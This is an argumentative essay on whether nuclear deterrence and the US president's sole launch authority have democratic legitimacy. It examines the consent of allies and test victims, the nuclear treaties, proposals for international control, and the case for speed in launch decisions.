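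NATO's members got a firmer commitment in 1962, when the United States and Britain undertook to consult them before using nuclear weapons "if time permits". There might well be no time if missiles were already in the air. Even with days to spare, the president could go ahead over an ally's objection, because the commitment did not require allies to consent. Allies that store American bombs for their own aircraft to carry, such as the Netherlands, could refuse to let the planes take off, but they could not stop an American submarine from firing.

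Citizens of these countries have also had little control over what their governments accept. Van Buuren cites the secret replacement of nuclear weapons on Dutch soil in the 1980s, when opposition to them had produced the largest protests in the country's history. She accepts that an ally may have chosen the nuclear umbrella democratically, but says it has given up control that it cannot take back, because its voters cannot remove an American president.

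Allies can leave the nuclear umbrella, however. In 1984, New Zealanders elected a government that had promised to ban nuclear-armed ships. The United States suspended its commitment to defend the country two years later, and New Zealand kept the ban. Leaving would be much more dangerous for Estonia, which borders Russia, and it would not shield any country from the atmospheric effects of a nuclear war. But an ally that debates the umbrella openly and stays under it has consented to the protection and to some of the risk that comes with it. This consent, like the consent Americans give through the defence budget, does not extend to a particular launch.

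### People near the tests

Some people have already been harmed. In February 1946 the American military governor of the Marshall Islands asked the 167 inhabitants of Bikini to leave their atoll so that the United States could test atomic bombs there. He said the tests were for the good of mankind. Their leader agreed, but American forces had occupied the islands two years earlier and Truman had already approved the plan, so it is unclear what would have happened if he had refused.

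The United States carried out 67 nuclear tests in the Marshall Islands by 1958. In March 1954 a hydrogen bomb exploded with about two and a half times the predicted force and dropped fallout on the people of Rongelap, whom the navy did not evacuate for two days. Marshallese leaders then petitioned the United Nations, which had made the United States trustee of the islands, to stop the tests. The UN's Trusteeship Council recommended precautions instead, and the tests went on for four more years. A tribunal later awarded the islanders more than $2 billion, but its fund ran out after paying a small fraction of that.

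The people of French Polynesia, where France carried out 193 tests between 1966 and 1996, had more formal say. They were French citizens and could vote for the president who ordered the tests. A committee of their own assembly had also ceded the two test atolls to the French state. But about 100,000 islanders could not outvote some 50 million people in mainland France, who lived on the other side of the world from the fallout. Giving everyone affected an equal vote is therefore not enough. Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey, whose proposal Song discusses, would give people power in proportion to what they stand to lose, which would have given the islanders much more influence over the tests.

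A government may also agree on behalf of people who have no real share in choosing it. Australia allowed Britain to test nuclear weapons in South Australia in 1953, but most Aboriginal Australians could not vote in federal elections until 1962. Democracy Now!'s *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty* (2026) includes an interview with Karina Lester, a Yankunytjatjara Anangu woman whose father, Yami Lester, lost his sight because of the tests. Governments also hid much of what they knew about fallout, so even people they did ask could not have given informed consent.

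### States that refuse

More than half of the world's countries have expressly rejected nuclear weapons. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which 122 states voted to adopt in 2017, forbids its members to make, test, possess, use or threaten to use them. By late 2026 it had 75 full members and 26 further signatories, according to *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026), a UN report reprinted by allAfrica. None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined, nor have NATO's members, Japan, South Korea or Australia.

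The members held their first review conference in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026. They adopted a declaration calling nuclear deterrence a "fallacy" and nuclear weapons a threat to the security of every state, according to Jiji Press's *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026). They also agreed to set up an international mechanism to help victims of nuclear use and testing, though the states that carried out the tests did not attend. The members put off creating a trust fund, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026), so it is unclear who will pay for the help in the long run.

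The prohibition treaty is the best evidence that other nations have not consented. Defenders of deterrence can no longer treat the silence of the governments that joined it as agreement. But the treaty binds only its members, so it does not oblige any nuclear-armed state to disarm. It also reflects the positions of governments, not necessarily those of their citizens, since some members, such as Cuba and Laos, are one-party states. Public opinion may be more hostile to the weapons than the membership suggests, since van Buuren cites polls showing high support for the treaty in countries that have refused to sign.

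The Marshall Islands, where the people of Rongelap had no choice about their exposure to nuclear fallout, also went to court. In 2014 it brought claims against all nine nuclear-armed states at the International Court of Justice, arguing that they had failed in a duty to negotiate disarmament. Only Britain, India and Pakistan had accepted the court's jurisdiction in advance. The other six could be brought before the court only if they consented, and they did not. In 2016 the judges dismissed the three remaining cases without deciding whether anyone had broken the law. They found that the Marshall Islands had not made its opposition clear enough beforehand for there to be a legal dispute. In the British case the judges split eight to eight, and the court's president cast the deciding vote.

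### Must a government answer to foreigners?

Defenders of the nuclear states can reply that governments answer to their own citizens. A French president who let Brazilians vote on how to defend France would neglect the people who elected him. Song argues that a democracy should have the same boundaries as a state. Political equality depends on rights that states enforce. People are also more willing to compromise and share wealth with those they feel some solidarity with, and they need representatives whom they can identify and remove. A worldwide electorate of several billion would meet these conditions poorly.

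These are good reasons not to let Brazilians vote in French elections, but weaker reasons for letting France expose Brazilians to famine without asking them. Similarly, my neighbours have no vote on how I decorate my house, but they have a claim against me if I store explosives in it.

A related reply is that the all-affected principle would give everyone a vote on almost everything. American interest rates affect borrowers in Kenya, and a Chinese subsidy can close a factory in Italy. Dahl was reluctant to dismiss the suggestion that Latin Americans should vote in US elections. One way to narrow the principle is to count only basic interests, such as security, nutrition and health. Song doubts that this narrows it much, because many decisions by powerful states affect basic interests abroad. That is a fair criticism of the principle as a general rule for elections. But people can reject the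 principle for interest rates and still accept it for a decision that might starve them.

Foreigners could also have a say without having a vote. David Miller has suggested that foreigners whom a state might coerce could send representatives to speak to its legislature before it decides. In *Democratically Binding*, Goodin (2011) argues that even if everyone in the world could ideally vote, there should be limits on what any electorate may decide. A rule against striking first might be one such limit, and it would protect foreigners without requiring them to vote.

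A deeper difficulty with the all-subjected principle is that no country can give its targets an equal say in its nuclear deterrent and still deter them. If Russians could vote on whether the United States should retaliate against Russia, they would presumably vote no, and the threat would deter nobody. Applied consistently, the principle therefore leads to disarmament, or to an arrangement in which no single state controls the weapons, rather than to a more inclusive kind of deterrence. Someone who believes that deterrence prevents catastrophic wars will take this as a reason to reject the principle.

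Someone who makes this argument may add that other countries benefit. *Nuclear Weapons Under Supranational Authority* (Cheneval, 2024) sets out the case for treating peace between the nuclear powers as a public good, like clean air, which people enjoy whether or not they pay for it. If nuclear weapons prevented a third world war, they also spared Brazil its consequences. But countries don't benefit equally. Ukraine had no nuclear weapons and no nuclear umbrella when Russia invaded it in 2022, and Russia's arsenal has made other countries more cautious about helping Ukraine.

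A country can benefit from other nations' nuclear weapons without having consented to the risk. At most, the benefit supports an argument that the country would have agreed if asked, and that argument loses its force once the country has said no, as members of the prohibition treaty have. The argument is stronger for countries that have neither joined the treaty nor sought protection under a nuclear umbrella, though a government may stay silent for many reasons, including not wanting to offend a nuclear power.

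### Does the Non-Proliferation Treaty count as consent?

The defenders can also point to the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which has been in force since 1970 and has 191 parties, nearly every state in the world. It recognises the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China as nuclear-weapon states because they had tested a weapon before 1967, and the other parties promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. Those parties expressly consented to something, and critics who say that other nations were never asked need to explain that consent. The treaty argument does not apply to India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined, or to North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003.

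The other parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty accepted the nuclear-weapon states' arsenals in return for a commitment, under Article VI, to pursue negotiations on disarmament in good faith. They did not agree to the arsenals being kept forever. If the nuclear-weapon states stop pursuing those negotiations, they can no longer cite the treaty as evidence that the other parties consent to their arsenals.

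The five can say they have partly disarmed. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986 and has just over 12,000 now. Article VI also sets no deadline. But the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026 without a successor, and the UN expects the global stockpile to grow.

The parties review the NPT every five years or so, and in May 2026 they failed to agree on a final document for the third time in a row. An early draft included the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely, as its members did in 1995, does not entitle anyone to keep nuclear weapons indefinitely. Later drafts dropped or weakened it, along with wording on no first use, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that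 the five nuclear-weapon states worked together to remove specific commitments to reduce the number and role of their weapons. Those edits did not change anyone's legal duties, and the talks collapsed mainly because the United States and Iran could not agree on a paragraph about Iran. But the edits suggest that the five are reluctant to be reminded of the condition on which other countries accepted their position.

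Countries have good reasons to stay in the NPT even if they do not approve of the five nuclear states it recognises. The treaty discourages their neighbours from building a bomb and supports their access to nuclear energy, and a state that left might face sanctions or worse. A defender could point out that any party may withdraw on three months' notice and almost none has, but this is weak evidence of approval. The NPT is good evidence that most governments agreed to let five states keep nuclear weapons for a time while those states negotiated to get rid of them, but poor evidence that those governments accept permanent possession. The treaty also does not authorise the five to use the weapons.

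### Putting the weapons under international control

If the problem is that a few states control weapons that endanger everyone, one remedy is to transfer the weapons to a body that answers to all states. Cheneval proposes that a supranational authority hold every nuclear warhead and take over all nuclear weapons research and all production of weapons-grade uranium. The authority would store the warheads disarmed and be subject to inspection by an independent body. He models this on French foreign minister Robert Schuman's 1950 plan to place French and German coal and steel under a common authority so that neither country could prepare for war against the other.

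Cheneval's argument concerns risk more than consent. If the chance of a nuclear war is *p* every year, the chance of getting through *n* years without one is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. At 1% a year, the chance of avoiding nuclear war for a century is about 37%. He thinks humanity should plan for tens of thousands of years, and over that time even a tiny annual risk adds up to a very large one. He compares a nuclear state to the owner of a dangerous dog, who may walk it only on a leash and with a muzzle.

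He does not want to abolish the weapons, partly because people would still know how to build them and partly because the weapons might one day deflect an asteroid. The prohibition treaty gives an international body a smaller role. Under the text printed in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), the treaty's members are to designate an authority to negotiate and verify the irreversible elimination of nuclear programmes, and that authority would have no arsenal of its own.

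The obvious worry is that an authority with the world's only nuclear weapons could misuse them. Cheneval answers that it would have one task and limited resources, unlike a world government, and that its warheads would not be ready to fire. He takes more seriously the objection that the great powers might again fight each other with conventional weapons if they had no nuclear ones. He admits that his plan would not make such a war materially impossible, in the way Schuman hoped pooling coal and steel would, but he hopes that the trust needed to hand over the weapons would make it less likely. He also grants his opponents too much when he says that nuclear powers have never fought a conventional war with each other, because India and Pakistan fought one at Kargil in 1999.

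An authority of this kind would partly satisfy the all-affected principle, since Brazil and the Marshall Islands would share control of the weapons. But governments would hold the seats, so people who had not chosen their rulers would be no better represented than before. Member states would still have to decide whether the Marshall Islands' vote should count as much as India's, and they would first have to persuade the nuclear powers to give up their weapons. The United States proposed an international atomic authority in 1946, when it was the only country with the bomb, and offered to surrender its weapons once inspections were working. The Soviet Union wanted the weapons destroyed before it accepted inspections, and the talks failed.

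## The defence of leaving the decision to one elected leader

The United States kept its bombs because the talks on international control failed, and somebody in Washington had to have the power to use them. Harry Truman had already claimed that power for the presidency, mainly to keep it from his generals. Defenders of sole authority can therefore present it as a democratic achievement, in which an elected civilian took the gravest military decision away from unelected generals. They add that nobody else has a better claim to make that decision.

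### How the president took control of the bomb

Truman did not issue the order to bomb Hiroshima. According to Knight-Boyle, General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, drafted a directive in July 1945 that named four possible target cities and told the air force to drop further bombs as soon as they were ready. George Marshall, the army's chief of staff, and Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, approved it. Groves later described the president's role as "one of noninterference". The historian Alex Wellerstein, interviewed by Thomas (2026) in *Q&A*, has found no evidence from the time that Truman saw the final order. He argues that Truman realised only afterwards that Hiroshima was a city and not a military installation, and that the second bomb surprised him.

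On 10 August, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, Groves reported that a third bomb would be ready in about a week. Marshall replied that nobody was to release it over Japan "without express authority from the President". Truman told his cabinet that he had stopped the atomic bombing because the thought of killing another 100,000 people was too horrible. He may also have had a diplomatic reason, since Japan had offered to surrender that morning.

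The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave custody of atomic weapons to a commission of five civilians appointed by the president. Two years later, during the Soviet blockade of Berlin, Defence Secretary James Forrestal wanted custody to pass to the armed forces. Truman replied that he did not propose "to have some dashing lieutenant colonel decide" when to drop one. This was a practical worry because the bombs had no locks, so anyone who had one could set it off.

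The National Security Council's *United States Policy on Atomic Warfare* (1948), known as NSC-30, put the rule in writing that September. It leaves the decision to the president "when he considers such decision to be required". Most of the rest of the paper argues against limiting the weapons, which fits the story of restraint less well. It says the Soviets should never have "the slightest reason to believe" that the United States might hold back. It also advises against putting the moral question to the American people in advance, and says that if they decide it at all, they should do so during an actual emergency.

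Officials had little time to consider a rule that has lasted for almost eighty years. In *Memorandum by the Director of the Office of Far Eastern Affairs*, Butterworth complained that the paper had reached him a few hours before the deadline for comments. In *Memorandum by the Assistant Secretary of State for Public Affairs*, Allen (1948) worried that the public might force a reluctant president to use the bomb, because people would not accept American casualties that a shorter war could have avoided. If Allen was right, a president who wanted to hold back might have to resist voters as well as generals.

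Under Marshall's note, nobody could use the bomb without the president's agreement, while NSC-30 makes that agreement enough by itself. Truman's fear of a dashing lieutenant colonel justifies requiring the president's agreement, but not making it enough. A law that also required a second civilian to agree would have kept the bomb from the generals just as well.

Still, Truman's control of the bomb probably did some good. Wellerstein credits it with helping to prevent further use of the bomb and to establish a norm against using it, according to S-USIH's review of his book on the subject. But the restraint came from Truman's own horror at what the bomb had done, so the same rule would not have restrained a president who did not share that horror.

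### From holding back to hitting back

The case for sole authority changed once the Soviet Union could attack the United States with nuclear weapons. *Nuclear Weapons, the War Powers, and the Constitution* (DiPippa, 2019) describes the influence of William Borden, an early writer on nuclear strategy who had foreseen this. Borden expected such a war to begin without warning and be decided within hours, so he concluded that the president should always hold the extensive powers that normally come only with a declared war. He thought the war would not even need public support, provided that a vital minority of defence workers stayed loyal. Scarry objects to nuclear weapons because they remove the need for public support.

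The need for speed was at first a reason to let more people decide. In 1956 Dwight Eisenhower asked his advisers to imagine a commander whose radar showed enemy bombers about to attack. He then gave some commanders permission to fire nuclear weapons without his approval. His successors withdrew that permission as warning systems and communications improved, and by then the usual argument for sole authority was that one person could respond quickly. Truman had adopted the rule to prevent nuclear use, but it now existed largely to allow a launch at short notice.

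John F. Kennedy admitted in 1962 that there was no logical reason for the president to have the decision to use nuclear weapons. "History had given him this power," he said. *Policy Roundtable* (Jackson, Tannenwald and colleagues, 2019) includes essays by two political scientists, Brendan Green and Rachel Whitlark, who try to supply a reason.

### The one person everybody could vote for

Green argues that the president has the strongest democratic authority to order a launch, because the president is chosen in a nationwide election under the rules of the Constitution. In his view, no other elected official can match that mandate. The defence secretary and the justices of the Supreme Court are appointed, and military officers have no democratic mandate at all. If the attorney general had to approve every launch, an unelected official could overrule the person with the best claim to speak for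 the whole country. Each further veto would also go to someone with a weaker mandate than the president's.

This theory of legitimacy reveals a real weakness in many proposals for reform. Knight-Boyle, who does not favour sole authority, agrees that letting appointed officials block a president's decision would be democratically troubling. She adds that a defence secretary the president had chosen would probably be a poor check anyway.

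But Green overstates the president's mandate when he calls the presidency "the one office elected by the majority of the entire nation". Donald Trump, who was president when Green wrote, had won in 2016 with nearly three million fewer votes than his opponent. Truman had inherited the office as vice president and had not yet won a presidential election when he took control of the bomb, or when the council adopted NSC-30 a few weeks before the 1948 vote. The vice president runs on the same national ticket, so requiring both to agree would not give a veto to anyone with a weaker electoral mandate.

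Scarry points out that the whole country elects Congress too, which is another difficulty for Green. He replies that Congress has abdicated its responsibility for national security, and that few of those who want to restore its dignity would welcome the foreign policy a legislature could manage. He admits that the modern presidency acquired its powers largely without constitutional amendment, but he values it for providing a workable political order in an age of fast weapons. These are reasons to think that Congress would use the power badly, but they do not show that it has a weaker claim to it.

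A veto is also a smaller power than a command, because an attorney general who could block a launch still could not order one. Democracies often let people with weak mandates block people with strong ones, as when judges strike down a popular law, and citizens accept this because they or their representatives set up the check beforehand. Green's argument is more persuasive for retaliation, where a veto might leave the country without the response its citizens had funded, than for first use, where a veto would usually just leave the weapons unused.

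The argument fits France, where voters elect the president directly and by a majority, better than it fits the United States. British and Indian prime ministers hold office because a parliament supports them, so by Green's reasoning the parliament has at least as good a claim to decide as they do. The argument doesn't apply to Xi Jinping or Kim Jong Un, who have no such mandate.

The defence also assumes that the elected person is the one deciding. CSIS's *Nuclear Command and Civilian Control* points out that when one person holds the launch power, that person's main source of information has enormous influence. For example, Groves said that if Truman made any decision in the summer of 1945, it was a decision not to upset existing plans.

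Green notes that few people worried about sole authority while Barack Obama was president, and both he and Whitlark think it unwise to change a long-standing rule because of one president. Their warning about motives is fair, but the rule will apply to every future president, so it has to be tolerable under the worst one voters are likely to choose.

### What doubt does to a deterrent

Whitlark starts from the always/never dilemma and argues that an additional veto would undermine the "always". If Congress had to approve a launch order, its 535 members might leak it, argue about it or fail to agree in time. An enemy who expected this might risk an attack. Allies might also doubt that the United States would defend them, and decide to build their own nuclear weapons. John Harvey, a former Pentagon official who also contributed to the roundtable, notes that Japan and South Korea have the industrial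 base to do so.

Her argument is partly about convenience, but it can be restated as an argument about legitimacy. Citizens who agreed to pay for a deterrent presumably wanted it to deter, so on this view a procedure that made it useless would defeat the purpose they had agreed to.

The evidence for this danger is thin. Whitlark gives no case in which an additional veto led an enemy to attack or an ally to arm itself. Green cites the Soviet Union's shared control of launch decisions. American officials regarded it as a vulnerability, but it did not lead to an attack either. Whitlark's example of nervous allies concerns remarks Trump made as a candidate and as president. Those allies doubted his willingness to defend them. Sole authority may have made their doubts worse, because an ally that depends on one person's promise has more to fear if that person changes his mind.

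Green also concedes that the right balance between "always" and "never" depends on what a country plans to do with its weapons. Destroying an enemy's missiles before launch requires great speed, but retaliating after an attack may not, although the threat to retaliate must still be credible. Part of the need for sole authority therefore comes from war plans that voters never saw.

In any case, the dilemma cannot settle who should decide, because it rests on the assumption that one person's order should be enough, which critics deny. By its standard, a launch is a failure if the proper person did not order it. If a president orders a reckless strike and it is carried out, the system has worked as designed.

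Whitlark doubts that any president could get permission from today's Congress to launch nuclear weapons, even with unlimited time, and she thinks enemies would take advantage of this. But if Congress would refuse even then, a president who launched alone would be acting without the consent of the people's representatives. Whitlark regards the refusal as a weakness in the deterrent, whereas someone who thinks a launch needs consent would say the check had worked.

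She does want Congress to do more in peacetime. Officials could discuss possible conflicts with its members well before a crisis, and Congress could fund new weapons only if the president discusses the war plans. That would improve prior authorisation without adding a veto. She would also teach presidents more about the weapons. Kennedy knew a good deal about them, but still balked when he learned that a single Soviet missile landing near an American city might cause 600,000 casualties.

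### Hamilton's executive and Hobbes's sovereign

Both essays draw on much older arguments. In *The Federalist 70*, published in March 1788 to persuade New Yorkers to ratify the Constitution, Alexander Hamilton defended a single president against people who wanted an executive council. He said that one person acts with more "decision, activity, secrecy, and dispatch" than a group, and that the difference grows with the size of the group. Whitlark says much the same about one president and 535 legislators.

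Hamilton also argued that when several people share a decision, each can claim that the others overruled him, and voters cannot tell whom to punish. In New York, the governor and a council shared the power of appointment, and they blamed each other when scandalous appointments came to light. Hamilton thought that a lone executive was easier to watch, and that a small council was especially dangerous because a clever leader could easily unite its members behind a bad plan.

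This is the best democratic reason for having one decision-maker, because it makes sole authority a means of accountability. It works well for presidents' peacetime choices, such as how many missiles to keep on alert, if voters can find out about them, but, as van Buuren's argument implies, it works badly for a launch that might kill most voters.

Hamilton did not think that one person should start a war. In *Federalist No. 69* he assured readers that the president would command the forces only as "first General and Admiral", whereas the British king could also declare war. In *Federalist No. 74* he said that directing a war required one person in charge. He also thought that quick decisions in a legislature were more often harmful than beneficial. His reasoning therefore supports letting a president retaliate after an enemy has begun a nuclear war, but gives little support to letting a president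 begin one.

HuffPost's *War Powers* reports that Pierce Butler, a delegate to the 1787 convention, wanted to let the president start wars because a president would "not make war but when the nation will support it". Butler, like Green, trusted the president to speak for the nation. Elbridge Gerry replied that he had never expected to hear such a motion in a republic, and the convention sided with him.

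Scholars disagree about how long Gerry's victory lasted. Fisher says in *Lost Constitutional Moorings* that all three branches of government respected it until 1950, when Truman went to war in Korea without asking Congress. John Yoo, a law professor who defends broad presidential war powers, argues in the Heritage Foundation's *Energy in the Executive* that presidents and Congresses have accepted the president's power to begin hostilities for much of the country's history. If Fisher is right, Truman, who kept the bomb from the generals, also freed the presidency from Congress's control over war.

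Green also appeals to Hobbes, who called the all-powerful state Leviathan. Green says he has learned to love Leviathan because it offers the best chance of survival. Hobbes wrote in *Of the Liberty of Subjects*, a chapter of *Leviathan* (1651), that "The end of Obedience is Protection". He argued that people submit to a ruler to stay alive, and owe obedience only while the ruler can protect them. In *A Review, and Conclusion*, he said he had written the whole book to show this relation between protection and obedience. A Hobbesian could therefore call a nuclear deterrent legitimate as long as it kept people safe, whether or not anyone had voted for it.

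Hobbes's argument is an awkward defence of an elected president. He accepted rule by an assembly, so his argument does not favour one person over many. He did not require an election either, so Kim Jong Un could use the argument as easily as an American president could. Hobbes even held that a ruler who executes an innocent subject does that subject no injustice, because the subject has authorised everything the ruler does, and few democrats would accept consent on those terms.

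Hobbes's account of obedience can also be used to argue against a launch. No government can shield its people from a large nuclear attack once the missiles are in the air, and one that provoked such an attack would lose its claim to be obeyed. Hobbes thought people could refuse an order to kill unless refusing would defeat the purpose for which they had set up the government. By that test, a missile crew might be entitled to refuse to begin a war that would destroy the country. A defender can answer that the weapons protect people by deterring an attack, so nobody has to fire them, but this justifies threatening a launch more easily than it justifies launching.

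### The people who might say no

Defenders also point to informal checks. Knight-Boyle uses Feaver's distinction between the military waking the president, because sensors have detected an attack, and the president waking the military. In the second case, nobody is in a hurry. Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, which runs the US nuclear forces, told her he would have asked why the president was calling about nuclear weapons and whether vital national interests were at stake, and would have brought other advisers into the conversation.

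Lawyers provide another check by reviewing the prepared strike options to make sure that each is necessary, distinguishes between civilians and military targets, and does not cause disproportionate harm. But even an enormous strike can meet these conditions. Greg Weaver, a former official of the Joint Staff, said that killing 7 million Russian civilians could be proportionate if it demonstrably saved 170 million Americans. A finding that an order is lawful also does not show that anyone has consented to it.

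Officers must refuse an unlawful order. In practice, only the senior officers at the command centre and Strategic Command would know enough to judge whether an order was lawful, because a crew in an underground capsule would not know why it had been given. An officer who refused a lawful order in wartime could face the death penalty. Weaver was not very worried about a president who went mad in peacetime, but he saw little protection against one who behaved erratically during a war.

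Whitlark recommends using the Twenty-fifth Amendment if a president becomes unfit or gives a clearly illegal order. It has the strongest democratic basis of these checks because Congress and the states adopted it openly. It allows the vice president and a majority of the cabinet to declare a president unable to serve, but they would have to act before the order went out, and the vice president would then hold the same sole authority.

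Senior officials have twice improvised a check on the president. In 1974, as the Watergate scandal destroyed his presidency, Richard Nixon was drinking heavily and talking wildly about nuclear weapons. His defence secretary, James Schlesinger, told military commanders to check with him or Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, before carrying out a nuclear order. Towards the end of Trump's first term, General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had similar fears about Trump, particularly after the attack on the Capitol in January 2021. He assured his Chinese counterpart that the United States was not planning a nuclear attack, and told officers involved in nuclear command to call him if the president gave an order.

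Neither Schlesinger nor Milley was elected or had the legal power to stop a launch, though many people will be glad that they intervened. The officers they instructed were not obliged to obey them. Whitlark says Schlesinger and the others who intervened had "questionable legal authority". Knight-Boyle quotes two Columbia University professors, Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman, who say that depending on military disobedience without clear legal backing is unreliable and constitutionally harmful.

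This is particularly awkward for Green, who objects to giving officers a formal veto because they have no mandate, but reassures readers that an unprovoked order to attack would more likely lead to a "soft coup" than to a nuclear strike. He therefore relies on officers to block the order informally, though he says they have no democratic right to do so. Truman claimed control of the bomb to keep the decision from the generals, and a soft coup would return it to them.

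He could reply that a coup might be excusable without being legitimate, just as someone may take a drunk friend's car keys without having any right to the car. That seems right for a single emergency, but it is a poor reason to leave the rules as they are, because people who expect such emergencies can agree in advance on who should intervene.

Green doubts that written rules would help, because determined presidents get round them. Eisenhower said publicly that a president who failed to act quickly to defend the country "should be hanged", and privately told members of Congress that in a real emergency he would act without them. The law forbade him to share custody of nuclear weapons with allies, but he gave them practical control of some and kept what he called "titular possession". These episodes show that the law only weakly restrains presidents. They also count against the argument from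 mandate, because voters elected Eisenhower to an office that required him to carry out the law.

### A mandate to do what?

Critics can accept most of what Green says about elections and still reject his conclusion. He argues that the president has a stronger claim to decide than the other people who might share the decision, but that claim may still be too weak to make the decision legitimate. Green almost admits this when he says that the president is best placed to make nuclear decisions legitimate, "insofar as such legitimacy is possible at all".

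An election decides who holds an office, but it does not make everything the winner does legitimate. A mayor who wins nine votes in ten cannot flood one neighbourhood to save the rest of the town unless a law allows it, and residents would expect that law to specify when. NSC-30 does not specify when the president may use nuclear weapons. Current US policy limits their use to "extreme circumstances" in which vital interests are at stake, but presidents set that policy and can change it.

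The council's answer in 1948 was that nobody could foresee how a war would begin, and that rules written too early could invite disaster. But a legislature could describe the circumstances for retaliation in one sentence, because someone else would already have used nuclear weapons. The circumstances that might lead a president to consider first use are much harder to foresee. That is a good reason to consult the people's representatives when those circumstances arise, if there is time.

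## Does the need for speed require a single decision-maker?

The time available to decide depends mainly on whether an enemy has already fired. A president may have less than ten minutes if missiles are on their way, but may have days when considering first use.

### An attack, minute by minute

A missile from Russia would take about half an hour to reach the United States. In Knight-Boyle's account, satellites with infrared sensors would detect the heat of the rocket engines almost instantly, and ground stations would pass the data to warning teams in Colorado and Nebraska and to the command centre at the Pentagon. The teams would judge how likely the attack was to be real. Officers would normally bring in increasingly senior people before disturbing the president, but if the attack looked massive, they would probably call the president at once.

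Confirming an attack takes longer because the military wants evidence from two kinds of instrument that work on different physical principles. It therefore also relies on five radar stations, in Greenland, Britain, Alaska, California and Massachusetts, which could pick up the missiles about ten minutes after launch. By then the president might be in a bunker or an aircraft, listening to a general explain the options. These are on a short list that a former military aide compared to a "Denny's breakfast menu". Planners cut it down from the original book of war plans after Jimmy Carter complained that the book was too dense to use in a hurry.

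Experts estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes from the first call before the country risked losing its ability to respond. Radars might confirm the attack with only a few of those minutes left, and the president could order a launch before that confirmation. The command centre could send the order in about a minute. Land-based missiles could be in the air two minutes after the crews received it, and submarines could fire after about fifteen. Nobody can recall a missile or disarm it in flight. Ronald Reagan wrote in his memoirs that he would have had six minutes to decide whether a blip on a radar screen justified Armageddon, and he asked how anyone could apply reason at a time like that.

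Several officials would already be on the line with the president during those minutes, and one of them could say "I agree" in a second or two. Requiring a second person's agreement would cause delay only if that person was out of reach or said no.

The armed forces faced a similar problem with their launch crews and solved it by having more crews than a launch requires. Only two of the five crews that control each squadron of 50 land-based missiles have to turn their keys, so the missiles would launch even if the other three refused or were dead. A country could likewise require the president and any one of five named officials to agree. The president might then seek out the most compliant of the five, which would make the check weaker than a veto held by one person. But the arrangement shows that a second person could be asked even when there is too little time to ask 535 members of Congress.

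### When there is no incoming missile

In 1985 the United States estimated that it would have two or three days to decide on a nuclear first strike if the Soviet Union attacked Western Europe. Van Buuren cites this figure to show that first use is much less urgent than retaliation. A country that was about to lose a conventional war, or that wanted to destroy an enemy's missiles before launch, would have less time, but still far more than a few minutes. She thinks a government could use that time to consult a small group of discreet legislators or judges. A fully public debate might provoke the enemy into striking first. If the enemy had no nuclear weapons, that danger would disappear, and the main drawback of a wider debate would be the loss of surprise.

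In his essay for Jackson and colleagues, Green argues that first use might be urgent if North Korea were about to fire its nuclear weapons, because the time needed to get past a veto in Congress or the Supreme Court "could spell doom". This is a difficulty for any rule that requires a vote of the whole Congress. But the president would be acting on a judgement about what Kim Jong Un was going to do, which is harder to check than the path of a missile. If that judgement was wrong, the president would have started a nuclear war while trying to prevent one. This is a reason to have a second person examine the evidence, even if there is no time for a debate.

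### Three conditions

Even when missiles are on their way, a shortage of time does not by itself mean that one person must decide. Van Buuren breaks the argument into three conditions, all of which must hold: the country must need to retaliate, need to do so within minutes, and have no other way of giving the order.

Retaliation cannot stop missiles already in the air. By retaliating, a large country might still destroy weapons the enemy was keeping for a further attack. A small country might have nothing left to save, in which case retaliating would be an act of revenge. By one estimate from 1954, ten hydrogen bombs of ten megatons each could effectively destroy the United Kingdom, and about fifteen would do the same to France.

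The threat of revenge may still deter an attack, so the dispute is about how certain retaliation has to be. Thomas Schelling, an economist who wrote on nuclear strategy, argued that an uncertain threat can deter. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz thought that a nuclear attack would be so devastating that leaders would avoid even a small risk of one. If they are right, a country can be safe without guaranteeing that it would retaliate. Nobody can test this properly, because deterrence succeeds when no attack happens. Van Buuren accepts that a government facing this uncertainty has a strong incentive to prepare for retaliation, and it would be hard to blame a government for doing so.

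The claim that retaliation must be immediate is much easier to doubt. Submarines at sea could fire days, weeks or even months after an attack, because an enemy cannot reliably find them. Britain keeps all its nuclear weapons on submarines, so a British prime minister would not lose them by waiting. India's strategy is to retaliate days or weeks after an attack, which would give it time to form a new leadership if the old one were dead. Van Buuren points out that this is riskier than a quick response, because a devastated country might fail to form a government, or another country might invade it first.

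The United States faces more time pressure mainly because of its 400 or so land-based missiles, which sit in silos whose locations Russia knows. To save them from a Russian attack, a president would have to "launch on warning", after sensors report the attack but before any warhead lands. William Perry, a former defence secretary, and Tom Collina, a policy analyst, want to end this option and take the missiles off high alert. They argue that deterrence does not require an immediate response.

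Greg Weaver, the former Joint Staff official, gave Knight-Boyle two objections to taking the missiles off alert. Their guidance systems are meant to run all the time and often fail when technicians turn them back on. And if both Russia and the United States took their missiles off alert, they would race to put them back on in a crisis, and whoever finished first might be tempted to strike. These are good objections, but a president could decide never to launch on warning and still keep the missiles on alert.

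Weaver also says that launching on warning matters mainly in a surprise attack on an ordinary day, when no bombers are on alert and only some of the submarines are at sea. In a crisis, the United States would send out more submarines and put bombers on alert, so it would depend less on its silos. Knight-Boyle warns that an enemy might mistake these preparations for the start of an attack. Still, if Weaver is right, speed matters most when an attack comes without a crisis beforehand. That is also when a warning is most likely to be false, because nobody has an obvious reason to attack.

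### Giving the order in advance

Submarines that survive an attack are useless for retaliation if everyone who could order them to fire is dead. Governments have dealt with this in several ways that do not require anyone to decide in ten minutes.

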